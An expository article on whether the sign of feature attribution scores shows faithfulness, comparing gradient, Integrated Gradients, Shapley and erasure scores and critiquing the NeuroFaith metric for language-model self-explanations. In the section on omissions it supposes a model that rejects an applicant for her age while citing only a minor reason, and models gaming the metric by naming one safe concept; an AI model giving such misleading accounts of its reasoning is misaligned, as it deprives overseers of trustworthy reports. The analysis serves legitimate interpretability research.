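# Whether the Sign of Feature Attributions Shows That an Explanation Is Faithful to the Model

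## Attribution scores, their signs, and what faithfulness means

Feature attribution methods explain a single output of a machine-learning model. They take a model, one input and one number that the model computed from that input, and give each part of the input a score for its share in the number. This number, called the target output, is usually a class's logit (its raw score, before conversion into a probability) or the probability itself. The scored features are pixels in an image classifier. In a language model, they may be words, or concepts and components inside the network. Most methods return signed scores. *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks* (Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues, 2017) describes the usual display, in which red marks the features that push the target output up and blue marks those that suppress it.

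Readers of such a display tend to take red as "for" and blue as "against". Some researchers go further and treat a positive score as evidence that an explanation is faithful, meaning that it accurately reflects how the model reached its output. Whether the sign supports that conclusion depends on how the method computes the score and on what is supposed to be faithful.

### A linear model

Ancona and colleagues use a model that predicts a person's capital in ten years from two investments, C = 1.05x₁ + 10x₂. With 100,000 dollars in the first and 1,000 in the second, the forecast is 115,000 dollars. The obvious score for each investment is its coefficient times its amount, which gives 105,000 and 10,000. (The paper prints 1,000 for the second score, which is a slip, because the scores would then not add up to the forecast.) Adding a debt x₃ of 20,000 dollars with a coefficient of −2 to this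 example gives a negative score, −40,000, and lowers the forecast to 75,000 dollars.

Here the sign and size of each attribution match the effect of removing the feature. Cancelling the debt raises the forecast by exactly 40,000, and withdrawing the first investment lowers it by exactly 105,000, whatever happens to the other two. Ancona and colleagues prove that the methods they compare give the right total for the removal of every possible group of features only if the model is linear, or behaves linearly on the task at hand. In that case, all the methods give the same attributions.

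"Effect" has two meanings here. If the first account is overdrawn, so that x₁ is −3,000, its coefficient is still +1.05, and paying money in would raise the forecast. But its contribution, the coefficient times the value, is −3,150, because an overdrawn account leaves the person worse off than an empty one. The coefficient measures what happens if the feature goes up a little, while the contribution measures the effect of the feature's present value compared with its absence. Ancona and colleagues call these local and global attribution.

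### Four ways to compute a score

In nonlinear models, the slope changes with the input, so an attribution method must specify which slopes it uses. Most methods also need a baseline, an input that represents the absence of the features, such as a black image or a vector of zeros. Below, f is the target output, x is the input and x′ is the baseline.

Gradient × input multiplies a feature's value by the slope of the output at the input itself:

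xᵢ · ∂f(x)/∂xᵢ

The score is positive when the feature's value and slope have the same sign, so that moving the feature slightly towards zero would lower the output. But the score can miss the effect of removing the feature entirely, because the slope only describes small changes. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives the example of a network with one feature, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), where ReLU keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. The output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At x = 2 the slope is zero, so the score is zero too, even though setting x to 0 would lower the output from 1 to 0.

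Sundararajan and colleagues designed Integrated Gradients to avoid this. It averages the slope along the straight line from baseline to input and multiplies the average by the distance the feature travels:

(xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

In the small network, with a baseline of 0, the slope is 1 on the first half of the line and 0 on the second. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives a score of 1, which is the whole change in the output. A positive score means that the feature's move away from the baseline raised the output on balance, though it may well have lowered it on some stretches of the line.

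The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a joint payoff among players. Let v(S) be the output when only the features in the set S are present, and let d be the number of features. The score of feature i is a sum over all sets S that leave i out:

φᵢ = Σ p(S) · (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)), with p(S) = |S|! (d − |S| − 1)! / d!

The difference v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) is the change in v when feature i is added to S, and p(S) is the probability that the features before i in a random ordering are exactly those in S. The score is therefore i's average contribution over all orderings. A feature that raises v when added to most sets but lowers it when added to others can still have a positive score. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, a widely used version that sets v(S) to the model's expected output given the values of the features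 in S. For a linear model with independent features, the SHAP score is the coefficient times the feature's distance from its average, so changing that baseline can reverse the sign.

Erasure is the most direct method. It removes the feature, runs the model again and takes the difference:

f(x) − f(x without i)

A positive score means that the output fell when the feature was removed. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) uses both signs. It identifies the representations that contribute to a decision by the harm from erasing them, and those that the model wrongly attends to by the benefit.

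The order of subtraction affects the sign of a score. *NeuroFaith* (Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues, 2025) erases concepts instead of words. It subtracts a concept vector (a direction in the model's hidden states that stands for a concept) at a strength λ between 0 and 1, fits a straight line to the probability of the model's answer as λ grows, and uses the line's slope as the score. If the concept supports the answer, the probability drops as λ grows, so the printed formula gives a negative score. The paper treats positive scores as the sign of importance, so the intended score is presumably the slope with its sign reversed.

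### Completeness

A method satisfies completeness when its scores add up to the output minus the baseline output:

Σ scoreᵢ = f(x) − f(x′)

Integrated Gradients has this property because of the fundamental theorem of calculus. At each point on the line, the output's rate of change is the sum over features of the model's slope in that feature times the feature's own rate of change. Integrating that sum along the line gives f(x) − f(x′). Shapley values have the property because, whatever order the features are added in, their successive contributions sum to the difference between the value with all features present and the value with none. The definition of v determines the value with none, which in SHAP is the model's average output.

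Gradient × input and one-at-a-time erasure usually lack completeness. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) states that gradient × input is complete only for linear models. This is slightly too strict, because the results of Ancona and colleagues imply that it is also complete for ReLU networks without bias terms (the constants a layer adds to its sums).

The table applies the four formulas to three small functions, each with a baseline of (0, 0). Sarpong and Commey use the product as their running example, and Sundararajan and colleagues use the minimum to show that Integrated Gradients and Shapley values can differ.

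| Scores for (x₁, x₂) | x₁x₂ at (1, 1) | min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) | x₁ + x₂ − 1.5x₁x₂ at (1, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | (1, 1) | (1, 0) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Integrated Gradients | (0.5, 0.5) | (1, 0) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Shapley value | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.5, 0.5) | (0.25, 0.25) |
| Erasure | (1, 1) | (1, 1) | (−0.5, −0.5) |
| Output minus baseline output | 1 | 1 | 0.5 |

For the product, the methods' scores differ only in size. For the minimum, they disagree on whether x₂ matters. Integrated Gradients gives it zero because x₁ is the smaller value all along the line from the baseline to the input, while erasure gives it full credit because the output drops to 0 without it. For the last function, the scores have opposite signs. Either feature alone brings the output to 1, but both together bring it only to 0.5. Removing one of the two therefore raises the output, which makes its erasure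 score negative. Averaging over the two orders in which the features can be added gives each a score of +0.25, because a feature adds 1 when it comes first and −0.5 when it comes second. None of these results is a mistake, because each method measures something different about the same model, input and baseline.

Completeness fixes only the sum of the scores, so it does not determine which sign is right either. For example, scores of 5 and −4 add up to 1, as do two scores of 0.5.

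### Faithfulness and plausibility

Much of this literature relies on the account of faithfulness in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020), an opinion paper on language-processing models. The paper distinguishes faithfulness, how accurately an explanation reflects the model's reasoning process, from plausibility, how convincing the explanation is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Jacovi and Goldberg worry about a judge who sees a model's prediction of whether a defendant will reoffend alongside an explanation that is plausible but misrepresents the model's reasoning.

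Jacovi and Goldberg also imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Its users would make better decisions, because highlighted punctuation would alert them to wrong predictions. Yet the highlighted tokens have nothing to do with how the model decided. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore hold that neither human judgement of an explanation's quality nor users' success with it can measure faithfulness.

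What can measure it is harder to say. Jacovi and Goldberg find that existing tests rest on three assumptions, which they set out without necessarily endorsing:

- Two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. A method that explains two such models differently is then unfaithful.
- A model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. Explanations should then be similar too.
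- Some parts of the input matter more than others, and their contributions are independent. A heatmap can then be faithful, and erasure can put it to a stress test.

The stress test deletes the features with the highest scores and checks whether the decision changes, or deletes those with the lowest scores and checks that it does not. *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (Zaman and Belinkov, 2022) gives the two standard formulas. Comprehensiveness is the drop in the predicted class's probability when the top-scored words are deleted, and it should be large. Sufficiency is the drop when only those words are kept, and it should be small. Under both measures, the probability may fall simply because a sentence with missing words is unlike the training data. Tests built on different assumptions can also disagree.

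The three assumptions concern importance and similarity, not the sign of a score, so anyone who wants to tie faithfulness to sign needs a further premise.

Jacovi and Goldberg's main proposal is to treat faithfulness as a matter of degree rather than a yes-or-no property. An explanation approximates the model's reasoning and loses information, so a critic can always find an input on which the two differ. A method may be faithful enough for classifying the sentiment of film reviews but not for question answering, or faithful enough in one region of the input space but not in another. On this view, a single wrong sign counts against a method but doesn't rule it out, and how often and where the signs are wrong matters more.

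### Three claims about sign

Three claims about sign and faithfulness are easy to confuse, but they differ in the condition a score must meet and in what is being judged.

The non-negativity claim is that scores that cannot be negative are faithful, or at least more faithful than signed ones. Such scores include raw attention weights and saliency maps that use the absolute value of the gradient. The claim is about the scores themselves, and it cannot be right as a general rule, because anyone can make scores non-negative by deleting the minus signs, and random positive numbers also meet the criterion.

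One result seems to favour dropping the sign. Zaman and Belinkov fine-tuned two multilingual models to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. They then measured how well the scores of English words correlated with the scores of the matching words in Bulgarian, German, Spanish and French translations. Gradient × input produces a number for every dimension of a word's vector, and these must be combined into one score per word. When they took a plain average, which keeps the sign, the correlation was 0.06. When they took the square root of the sum of squares, which is never negative, it was 0.72. For Integrated Gradients, the correlations were 0.19 and 0.61 respectively.

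The gap is large, but cancellation explains it better than any advantage of non-negative scores. Averaging across dimensions lets positive and negative values offset each other, leaving a small, unstable remainder. Saliency, whose values are already absolute, scored about 0.57 either way, which is consistent with cancellation causing the gap. The measure also gives higher scores for consistency between translations, so a fixed rule that favoured nouns over articles would probably score well without using the model at all.

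A single-polarity method, whose scores cannot be negative by construction, cannot show evidence against the target class. Ancona and colleagues found such evidence in some inputs. In an image of a handwritten digit, for example, blanking out certain pixels raised the target output. Scores can also be non-negative because of how the model behaves. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023), in *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, note that others have found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims for Integrated Gradients. They characterise the wider family of path methods with axioms that include "non-decreasing positivity", which requires that no feature receive a negative score if the output cannot fall on the way from baseline to input. A method that satisfies this axiom can still return negative scores for other models.

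The use claim is that a positive score shows that the model uses the thing named. Here the scores are used to judge a verbal explanation. Bhan and colleagues apply this claim to self-explanations, the free-text reasons that a language model gives for its own answers. They extract the concepts that the text names, score each one against the model's hidden states, and define faithfulness as the share of concepts that score above zero. Suppose a model answers that the director of the film *Persona* comes from Sweden, and explains that the director is Ingmar Bergman. In this kind of task, the concept "Bergman" scores 1 if a decoding method finds it in the relevant hidden states and 0 if it does not.

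The example also shows why "non-negative" is a weaker condition than "positive". A score of zero is non-negative, even though it means that the method found nothing. If scores only had to be zero or more, every explanation in the *Persona* task would pass, including one that named the wrong director. The same problem arises where scores are signed. In their classification tasks, Bhan and colleagues set a score to zero when the measured effect is not statistically significant. An explanation that names four concepts, with scores of 0.3, 0.1, 0 and −0.2, has a faithfulness of 2/4 if scores must be positive and 3/4 if they need only be non-negative, because the weaker condition also counts the concept with no detectable effect.

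The share of concepts that pass is a matter of degree, as Jacovi and Goldberg wanted, but each concept still passes or fails on its sign. If the attribution score misrepresents the model, the test can also fail a faithful explanation or pass an unfaithful one.

The direction claim is that a score is itself faithful only if it has the same sign as the feature's effect. Potyka, Yin and Toni (2022), in *Towards a Theory of Faithfulness*, call a method locally qualitatively faithful if, close enough to the input, the output rises with any feature that has a positive score and falls as any feature with a negative score rises. This definition uses the feature's local effect. The overdrawn account has a positive coefficient but a contribution of −3,150, so gradient × input would fail their test there, even though the negative score correctly gives the direction of the overdraft's effect compared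 with an empty account. Anyone who checks a sign against an effect therefore has to specify whether that effect is local or relative to a baseline such as the empty account.

Potyka and colleagues' basic definition places no condition on a score of zero, so a method that returned zero for every feature would satisfy it. Their strong version requires that a feature with a zero score have no effect nearby. The direction claim makes a matching sign necessary for faithfulness but not sufficient. In practice, even a matching sign can be hard to achieve. Ancona and colleagues report that all the gradient-based methods they tried on Inception V3, a large image classifier, were poor at predicting the sign.

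The use claim and the direction claim can lead to opposite conclusions about the same score. Suppose the forecasting model came with a verbal explanation that mentioned the debt. The debt's score is −40,000, and removing the debt raises the forecast by 40,000, so the score is fully faithful under the direction claim. But a metric that counts concepts with scores above zero would classify the mention of the debt as unfaithful.

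## The view that a positive score shows the model uses what the explanation names

Most tests of a language model's self-explanations compare the model's inputs with its outputs. In a counterfactual test, for example, researchers edit a question so that the answer changes, ask the model to explain the new answer, and check whether the explanation mentions the edit. Bhan, Vittaut and colleagues (2025), in *Did I Faithfully Say What I Thought?*, object that the edit may not be the whole reason for the new answer, because the model may now rely on some other part of the text. They add that such a test never examines the model's internal process, which a faithful explanation should reflect.

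One of their examples shows that an explanation can pass a behavioural test without matching the text decoded from the model's hidden states. A model completes the sentence "The father of Carol Chomsky is" with "Harry Abraham Schatz". When the researchers ask about the father of her spouse instead, the model correctly answers "William Chomsky". It explains that her husband is Morris Halle and that Halle's father was William Chomsky. The explanation mentions the spouse, so it passes the counterfactual test. But when the researchers decode the model's hidden states at Carol Chomsky's name, the decoded text describes Noam Chomsky, who was in fact her husband, and does not mention Halle.

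Their metric, NeuroFaith, turns this comparison into a number. For an explanation that names the concepts c₁, …, cₙ, it is the share whose score inside the model, I(cᵢ), is above zero:

F = (1/n) Σ 1[I(cᵢ) > 0]

The term 1[…] equals 1 if the condition in the brackets holds and 0 if it doesn't.

The word "because" gives a good reason to put the threshold at zero. Someone who says "I filed this article under business because it discusses companies" claims that the companies counted in favour of business. That claim is false if they made no difference or counted against business, so only a positive score supports it. The threshold works less well for "although", since accurately mentioning something that counts against the answer lowers the explanation's faithfulness, as with the debt in the forecasting example.

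The paper's September 2025 text applies NeuroFaith only to two-hop questions, which require an intermediate fact. The January 2026 revision adds text classification. The two versions of the metric compute I(c) very differently, and a score above zero means something different in each.

### Finding the intermediate entity in two-hop questions

In the *Persona* question, the intermediate entity is Ingmar Bergman. Bhan and colleagues let the model answer, then ask it for a simple explanation. A second language model, Qwen3-32B, extracts the director named in the explanation.

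The researchers then look for that name in the hidden states at the last token of the film's title. They use seven fairly early layers, because earlier research had located the first step of such reasoning there. They decode each hidden state with Patchscopes, a method that inserts the state into a separate prompt in place of a dummy word and lets the model continue writing. The prompt here is "What is the following? Answer briefly", and they treat the continuation as a description of what the state contains. The January revision inserts each state at two different layers, which gives fourteen descriptions per question. I(c) is 1 if any of the fourteen contains the name from the explanation, and 0 otherwise.

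This score cannot be negative, so a positive score means only that at least one description contains the name. Decoding more layers can therefore raise the score but never lower it. The September text also describes stricter rules, such as taking the minimum, which would require every description to contain the name.

In the September experiments, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, two small open models from Google, answered 24.7% and 28.9% of the questions correctly. Their explanations named the right intermediate entity in 62.3% and 52.9% of cases, but the researchers found that entity in the hidden states in only 17.8% and 21.6%. By the metric, 22.8% and 23.6% of the explanations were faithful.

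Bhan and colleagues also sort the correct answers by whether the explanation named the right entity and whether decoding found it. The table combines the figures from the two texts. The last row is the sum of the first two.

| Share of correct answers, % | 2B, Sept. 2025 | 9B, Sept. 2025 | 2B, Jan. 2026 | 9B, Jan. 2026 | 27B, Jan. 2026 | Mistral 7B, Jan. 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right entity named, and found | 18.7 | 28.5 | 40.3 | 54.0 | 62.4 | 50.9 |
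| Wrong entity named, and found | 6.5 | 0.7 | 8.1 | 6.8 | 6.4 | 5.2 |
| Right entity named, but not found | 37.9 | 40.4 | 17.7 | 20.0 | 15.3 | 19.3 |
| Wrong or no entity named, right one found | 0 | 0 | 6.1 | 4.2 | 3.1 | 4.0 |
| Wrong or no entity named, neither found | 8.7 | 34.4 | 27.8 | 14.9 | 12.8 | 20.6 |
| Faithful | 25.2 | 29.2 | 48.4 | 60.8 | 68.8 | 56.1 |

The first five rows cover every possibility, so each column should add up to 100. The January columns do, apart from rounding. The September columns add up to 71.8 and 104.0, so some of the September figures must be wrong. The faithful shares match those the same text reports separately, which suggests the errors are in the third to fifth rows.

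In one case in the second row, a model correctly answered "Japan" but named the wrong intermediate entity, Square Enix. The researchers also found Square Enix in the hidden states, so the metric counts the explanation as faithful to the model even though it is factually wrong. A fact-check would detect only the error. The third row contains the opposite case, which Bhan and colleagues call an "explainer parrot". A model answered "Germany" and correctly named Wim Wenders, but the researchers did not find his name in any decoded state. They suggest that the model may have produced the expected explanation after the fact.

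A score of zero is weak evidence for that, however. For the same layers of the same two Gemma models, the faithful share of correct answers roughly doubled between September and January. Between those dates, Bhan and colleagues replaced the Selfie decoder with Patchscopes, changed the prompt that asks for the explanation, removed questions with subjective or ambiguous relations, and limited how often any one answer could occur. The published figures don't show how much each change contributed. But the models were the same, so many of the "parrots" of September may have been answers whose entities the first decoder missed, or a product of the questions. Bhan and colleagues had warned in September that they might have searched too few hidden states.

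The results depend on the choice of questions. For correct answers from Gemma-2-27B, the faithful share was 68.8% on the original set but 27.3% on Socrates, another set of two-hop questions. The model answered only 3.4% of the Socrates questions correctly, so the 27.3% figure may be based on few cases. Changing the extractor, the model that reads the explanations, had much less effect. When the researchers used Phi-4 instead, the new faithfulness scores had correlations of about 0.87 to 0.91 with the old ones.

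Larger models also do not always look more faithful. For correct answers, the January figures rise with size from 48.4% to 68.8% in the Gemma family. For wrong answers, the corresponding categories add up to 57.6%, 55.0% and 60.2%, with no clear trend. The smallest model's explanations were therefore more often faithful when its answer was wrong. In most of these cases it had found the right intermediate entity and then failed at the second step.

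A positive score is better evidence than a zero, because a decoder is unlikely to produce "Square Enix" by accident. It shows that the information is present where the researchers looked, but not that the model used it.

Bhan and colleagues also tried to make explanations more faithful. They trained a linear probe on the model's hidden states to distinguish faithful from unfaithful explanations, then pushed those states in the "faithful" direction while the model wrote its explanation. Where the right entity was present but the explanation had left it out or named another, 39.5%, 57.8% and 40.4% of explanations became faithful in the three Gemma models, from smallest to largest. Only 1% to 2% of the "parrots" did. This difference is expected, because explanations in the first group only have to name an entity that decoding has already found, while the parrots already name the right entity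 but the decoded states contain nothing to match it.

### Erasing concepts in classification

In the classification version, Bhan and colleagues change the hidden states instead of reading them, which makes it more plausible that the score measures what the model uses. They work with two datasets of 4,000 texts each. AG News contains news articles in four classes (world, sport, business, and science and technology), and Ledgar contains contract clauses in four classes (amendments, survival, terminations and terms). Both datasets label the concepts in each text, such as "financial markets" or "notice periods".

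For each concept, the researchers look for a concept vector, a direction in the hidden states that separates texts with the concept from texts without it. They keep only concepts whose vectors do this with an F1 score above 60%. F1 combines the share of detections that are right with the share of true cases detected. In Gemma-2-27B, the F1 score is 91% for "effect of termination" but only 63% for "scores" in sports articles, so some vectors detect their concepts much better than others.

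The model then classifies a text and explains its choice, and Qwen3-32B judges which of the labelled concepts the explanation presents as relevant. For each of these, the researchers erase the concept vector c from the hidden states h at eleven strengths:

h → h − λc, with λ = 0, 0.1, 0.2, …, 1

The concept's score is the slope β₁ of the line fitted to the resulting probabilities p of the class the model originally predicted. The researchers keep the score only if the slope is significant in a t-test, with a p-value of 0.01 or less.

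In the two-hop version, a positive score means that a concept can be read out of the model, while in the classification version it means that removing the concept changes the answer in a particular direction. Bhan and colleagues trained the linear probe on one task and tested it on another. If both versions measured the same property, a probe trained to detect faithful explanations of two-hop answers should also detect faithful explanations of classifications. In Gemma-2-27B, its F1 score was 61.3% on AG News but 36.1% on Ledgar. In Gemma-2-9B, the scores were 47.2% and 40.0%. Transfer between the two classification datasets was not much better, at 63.1% in the largest model and about 42% to 45% in the others, so some of the failure may come from the probes or the texts. Even so, these figures give little support to the idea of a single internal signal of faithfulness.

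### Which sign means support?

Erasing a concept that supports the answer gives a negative slope β₁, but the formula for F counts only scores above zero. Read literally, the January 2026 text therefore counts a supporting concept as unfaithful, and a concept as faithful if removing it makes the predicted class more probable.

The appendix of the same text gives a second way to compute the score, based on TCAV, an earlier method that measures how sensitive an output is to a concept direction. Here the score is the inner product of the concept vector and the gradient of the predicted class's probability, ⟨c, ∇p(h)⟩. It is positive when moving the hidden state towards the concept raises the probability, so a supporting concept gets a positive score.

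The two formulas have opposite signs by construction. When the researchers edit a single hidden state, the chain rule gives the slope of the erasure curve at its starting point:

d/dλ p(h − λc) at λ = 0 is −⟨c, ∇p(h)⟩

For small edits, the erasure score is therefore the negative of the gradient score, so a concept that passes under one formula fails under the other for the same model. Yet the text presents the two formulas as interchangeable ways to compute concept importance.

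The reported examples suggest that the researchers intended a positive score to mean support. In one, the explanation of an AG News classification names "sport event" and "athletic competition", and both count as important, so its faithfulness is 1. The researchers also cite "companies" in explanations of the class "world" as a counterintuitive link that NeuroFaith correctly marks as unfaithful. Both results make sense if a minus sign is missing from the formula, but they do not prove it, because "companies" would also be marked unfaithful if it had no significant effect. In the abstract of the 2026 version for the machine-learning conference ICML, Bhan and colleagues say that the method tests whether concepts "actually influence the model's predictions". This leaves open another reading, because a concept can influence a prediction in either direction. The slopes behind the published scores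 would show which rule the researchers applied.

The choice affects the results. Suppose a model assigns an article to "business" with probability 0.80, and its explanation names three concepts. Removing "financial markets" lowers the probability linearly to 0.50, removing "global politics" raises it to 0.85, and removing "companies" has no significant effect.

| Concept named | Slope | Formula as printed | Sign reversed | Size only |
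|---|---|---|---|---|
| Financial markets | −0.30 | fails | passes | passes |
| Global politics | +0.05 | passes | fails | passes |
| Companies | set to 0 | fails | fails | fails |
| Faithfulness | | 1/3 | 1/3 | 2/3 |

The printed formula and its reversal both give 1/3, but for different concepts, so someone who saw only the total would not notice the mistake. The totals match only because one significant concept counts for the answer and one counts against it. If "global politics" had a slope of −0.05, the printed formula would give 0 and the reversed one 2/3. In general, the printed formula gives the share of named concepts that count against the answer, the reversed one gives the share that count for it, and the size-only rule gives the sum of the two.

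Reversing the sign is the best repair if every named concept is presented as a reason for the answer. Ignoring the sign would accept an explanation that cites "global politics" as a reason for choosing "business", even though the concept made that choice less likely. But Qwen3-32B judges only whether the explanation gives the concept a meaningful impact on the category, not whether it presents the concept as a reason for or against that category. Even the repaired metric would therefore penalise an explanation that correctly names a concept as a reason against the answer.

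The gradient version produces one score for each hidden state, and the researchers must combine these into an overall score. Bhan and colleagues allow the minimum, the maximum or the average. A concept with local scores of 0.4, 0.1 and −0.2 passes under the maximum (0.4) and the average (0.1) but fails under the minimum (−0.2), even though the model and the text are the same.

### What the significance test measures

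A t-test is normally used to check whether an apparent trend could be an accident of sampling. The trend might vanish if researchers measured other patients, or measured the same ones again. Here the model, the text and the concept vector are all fixed, and the model computes one probability for each value of λ, so the eleven probabilities are not a sample in that sense. Running the model again would give the same eleven numbers, apart from small rounding differences.

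The deviations from the fitted line therefore mostly measure how far the response is from a straight line, not noise. The test statistic is the slope divided by its standard error, which depends only on the size of those deviations and the spacing of the λ values. With eleven points and a threshold of 0.01, the slope is significant when the straight line accounts for more than about 54% of the variance in the probabilities. The test is thus a test of linearity, and it can be wrong both when it finds a significant slope and when it does not.

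A very small effect can pass the significance test. If the probability falls from 0.90 to 0.88 in an almost perfectly straight line, the deviations from that line are tiny, so the slope is highly significant. Once the sign is corrected, the concept counts in full as something the model used.

A very large effect can fail the significance test. Suppose the probability stays at 0.90 for the first ten values of λ and drops to 0.10 at the last, when the researchers subtract the whole vector. Removing the concept reverses the decision, but a straight line accounts for only 25% of the variance, the t-statistic is about 1.7 in absolute value, and the p-value is about 0.12. The procedure therefore sets the score to zero, and the explanation gets no credit for naming the concept that decided the answer. Sudden drops like this are plausible in classification, because a probability can stay close to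 1 while the evidence behind it weakens. The procedure would also score a probability that falls and then recovers as λ grows as no effect.

These scores are uncertain for two reasons that the t-test does not address. First, a different set of training texts would give a slightly different concept vector. Researchers could estimate this variation by retraining the vector several times. Second, subtracting any vector of that length, even a random one, might lower the probability because it disturbs the model. Researchers could check for this by comparing the concept's slope with the slopes of many random vectors of the same length. If a concept passed both checks, its score could not easily be due to chance.

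### Size, omissions and overlapping concepts

Once a concept has passed or failed, the metric ignores the size of its effect. Suppose one explanation names a single concept whose removal lowers the probability by 0.02. Its faithfulness is 1. A second explanation of the same answer names one concept whose removal lowers the probability by 0.60 and another whose removal has no effect, so its faithfulness is 1/2. A user learns far more about the decision from the second explanation, but the metric ranks it lower.

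The first explanation also leaves out the main reason, and this doesn't lower its score. NeuroFaith divides by the number of concepts that the explanation names, so a concept that the model relied on but the explanation never mentions does not enter the calculation. The metric therefore measures precision (how much of what the explanation says is right) but not recall (how many of the concepts the model relied on are named). This is a serious gap when self-explanations are used to detect bias. A model that rejects a job applicant because of her age, but cites only a real, minor weakness in her references, could get a perfect score. If models were trained to do well on the metric, the easiest strategy would be to name only one safe concept.

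The extraction step misses another kind of error. In classification, Bhan and colleagues save computation by checking an explanation only for concepts labelled as present in the input text. The metric therefore never tests concepts that the explanation mentions but the text does not contain, or any reason outside the list of labelled concepts. Hallucinated reasons are among the clearest cases of unfaithfulness, but they cannot lower the score in this version of the metric.

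Overlap between concepts can raise the faithfulness score. The AG News list includes "global politics", "international relations", "foreign affairs" and "international events". Their vectors probably point in similar directions, since the same articles will tend to have all four. One general remark about diplomacy could then count as naming four concepts, which would all pass or fail together. The sports example above has the same problem. "Sport event" and "athletic competition" are close to being one concept, so a faithfulness of 2/2 there is hardly more evidence than 1/1.

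None of this refutes the basic idea that a positive effect inside the model is evidence that the model uses what the explanation names. In the classification version, with the sign corrected and a sound significance test, a positive score would be evidence that a concept vector helped produce the answer. Showing that the explanation is faithful would take much more, because faithfulness also depends on what the explanation left out and how much each of its reasons mattered. In their September text, Bhan and colleagues say that the method cannot perfectly capture the model's inner reasoning. They describe it as a step forward in measuring self-consistency, though they keep the word "faithfulness" for convenience.

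### Comparing the answer's scores with the explanation's

Attribution agreement is the main alternative that also uses more than the model's outputs. Researchers compute attribution scores for the answer and for the explanation, then correlate the two sets. A high correlation means the same parts of the input mattered for both. Bhan and colleagues include the method from a 2024 paper by Letitia Parcalabescu and Anette Frank in this category, and credit the paper with the view that most existing tests measure self-consistency rather than faithfulness.

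In this approach, a negative score does not count against the explanation. Suppose three words have scores of 0.5, −0.3 and 0.1 for the answer, and 0.4, −0.2 and 0.1 for the explanation. The correlation is exactly 1, and the second word contributes to the agreement because its score is low in both. If the scores were instead 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 for the answer and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 for the explanation, they would all be positive, but their correlation would be −1. A rule that only required positive scores would accept every word in the second case.

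Correlation also protects against sign problems like the one in NeuroFaith's erasure formula, because it stays the same if researchers accidentally reverse the sign of every score for both the answer and the explanation. It compares the relative sizes of the scores, so it will be low if the explanation depends mostly on a word that matters little to the answer.

Attribution agreement does not take into account what the explanation says. In the Chomsky example, the words "father", "spouse", "Carol" and "Chomsky" could well matter for both the answer and the explanation. The correlation would then be high, even though the explanation names the wrong husband. Bhan and colleagues use this case to argue that agreement is too lenient, and report that NeuroFaith did better on average in their own comparison. Agreement can also require a lot of computation, which is why they did not run it on Gemma-2-27B.

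Agreement methods can work with internal states as well as words. Yeo, Satapathy and Cambria (2025), in *Towards Faithful Natural Language Explanations*, use activation patching, which identifies the internal activations that have a causal effect by replacing them during a run and measuring how the output changes. Their metric, Causal Faithfulness, measures how consistent these effects are between the answer and the explanation. Among models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, they found that those with alignment training tended to give more faithful and more plausible explanations. The metric examines more of the model's internals than word-level agreement does, but it still compares where the computation takes place, so the same activations could produce both the answer and an explanation that describes them wrongly.

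In *Measuring the (Un)Faithfulness of Concept-Based Explanations*, a study of vision models, Kumar and Ahuja (2026) hold that checking whether concepts represent a model's computation requires a surrogate, a simpler function that combines the concepts to compute the output. If an important concept is missing, or has the wrong sign or size, the surrogate will generally get the output wrong. Under this standard, a list of concepts that each have a small positive effect would not be enough to represent the model's computation.

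The other paper, *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, proposes a metric called Normalized Simulatability Gain and applies it to 18 models. The metric measures how much an explanation helps an observer predict the model's behaviour on related inputs. In the example of the job applicant, an observer who read only about her references would expect the model to treat an older and a younger candidate with the same references alike. If the model treated them differently, the prediction would fail and the explanation would lose credit. NeuroFaith can still give that explanation full marks, since the references did have a positive effect. But a test of prediction cannot show whether the model computed its answer as the explanation describes, because a different process could produce the same behaviour on all the test inputs.

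## The view that the sign must match the direction of the effect

Under NeuroFaith, an explanation gets no credit for naming a concept with a negative score, however accurate that score is. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, instead judge the score itself by two conditions. Its size should correspond to how much the feature matters (importance correlation), and its sign should show whether the feature raises or lowers the model's confidence in its prediction (polarity consistency). Under these conditions, a score of −0.4 is as faithful as a score of +0.4 if the feature does lower that confidence.

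Liu and colleagues argue that a method that gets the size of a feature's effect right but not its direction can mislead people, because they will assume a highlighted feature supports the prediction. In one example, they tested BUTD, a model that answers questions about images. They removed the 10% of image regions with the highest attention weights, the numbers that set how much each region feeds into the answer. In many cases, the model became more confident in its original answer, even when the attention weights closely tracked the importance of the regions.

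### What gradient scores can guarantee

The local qualitative faithfulness of Potyka and colleagues, defined above, formalizes the sign condition for models with continuous features. They prove several results about the simplest score, the gradient ∂C/∂xᵢ, where C, the probability of a class, is a smooth function of the features.

If feature i changes by a small amount h, the probability C changes by approximately h · ∂C/∂xᵢ. When the gradient is positive, the probability therefore rises if h is positive and falls if h is negative, as the definition requires of a positive score. So the gradient is always locally faithful. Any other locally faithful method must match the gradient's sign, except where the gradient is zero. If such a method gives a positive score, the ratio of the change in C to h must be positive for every small h. The gradient is the limit of that ratio, so it cannot be negative.

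The guarantee holds over a feature's whole range only if the probability never changes direction as the feature grows. Potyka and colleagues give the example of an anomaly detector, C(x) = φ(x²), where φ is the logistic function, which turns any number into a probability. The detector gives a probability of 0.56 at x = −0.5, 0.50 at x = 0 and 0.73 at x = 1. Raising x from −0.5 to 1 first lowers the probability and then raises it, so no single sign describes the effect of x everywhere.

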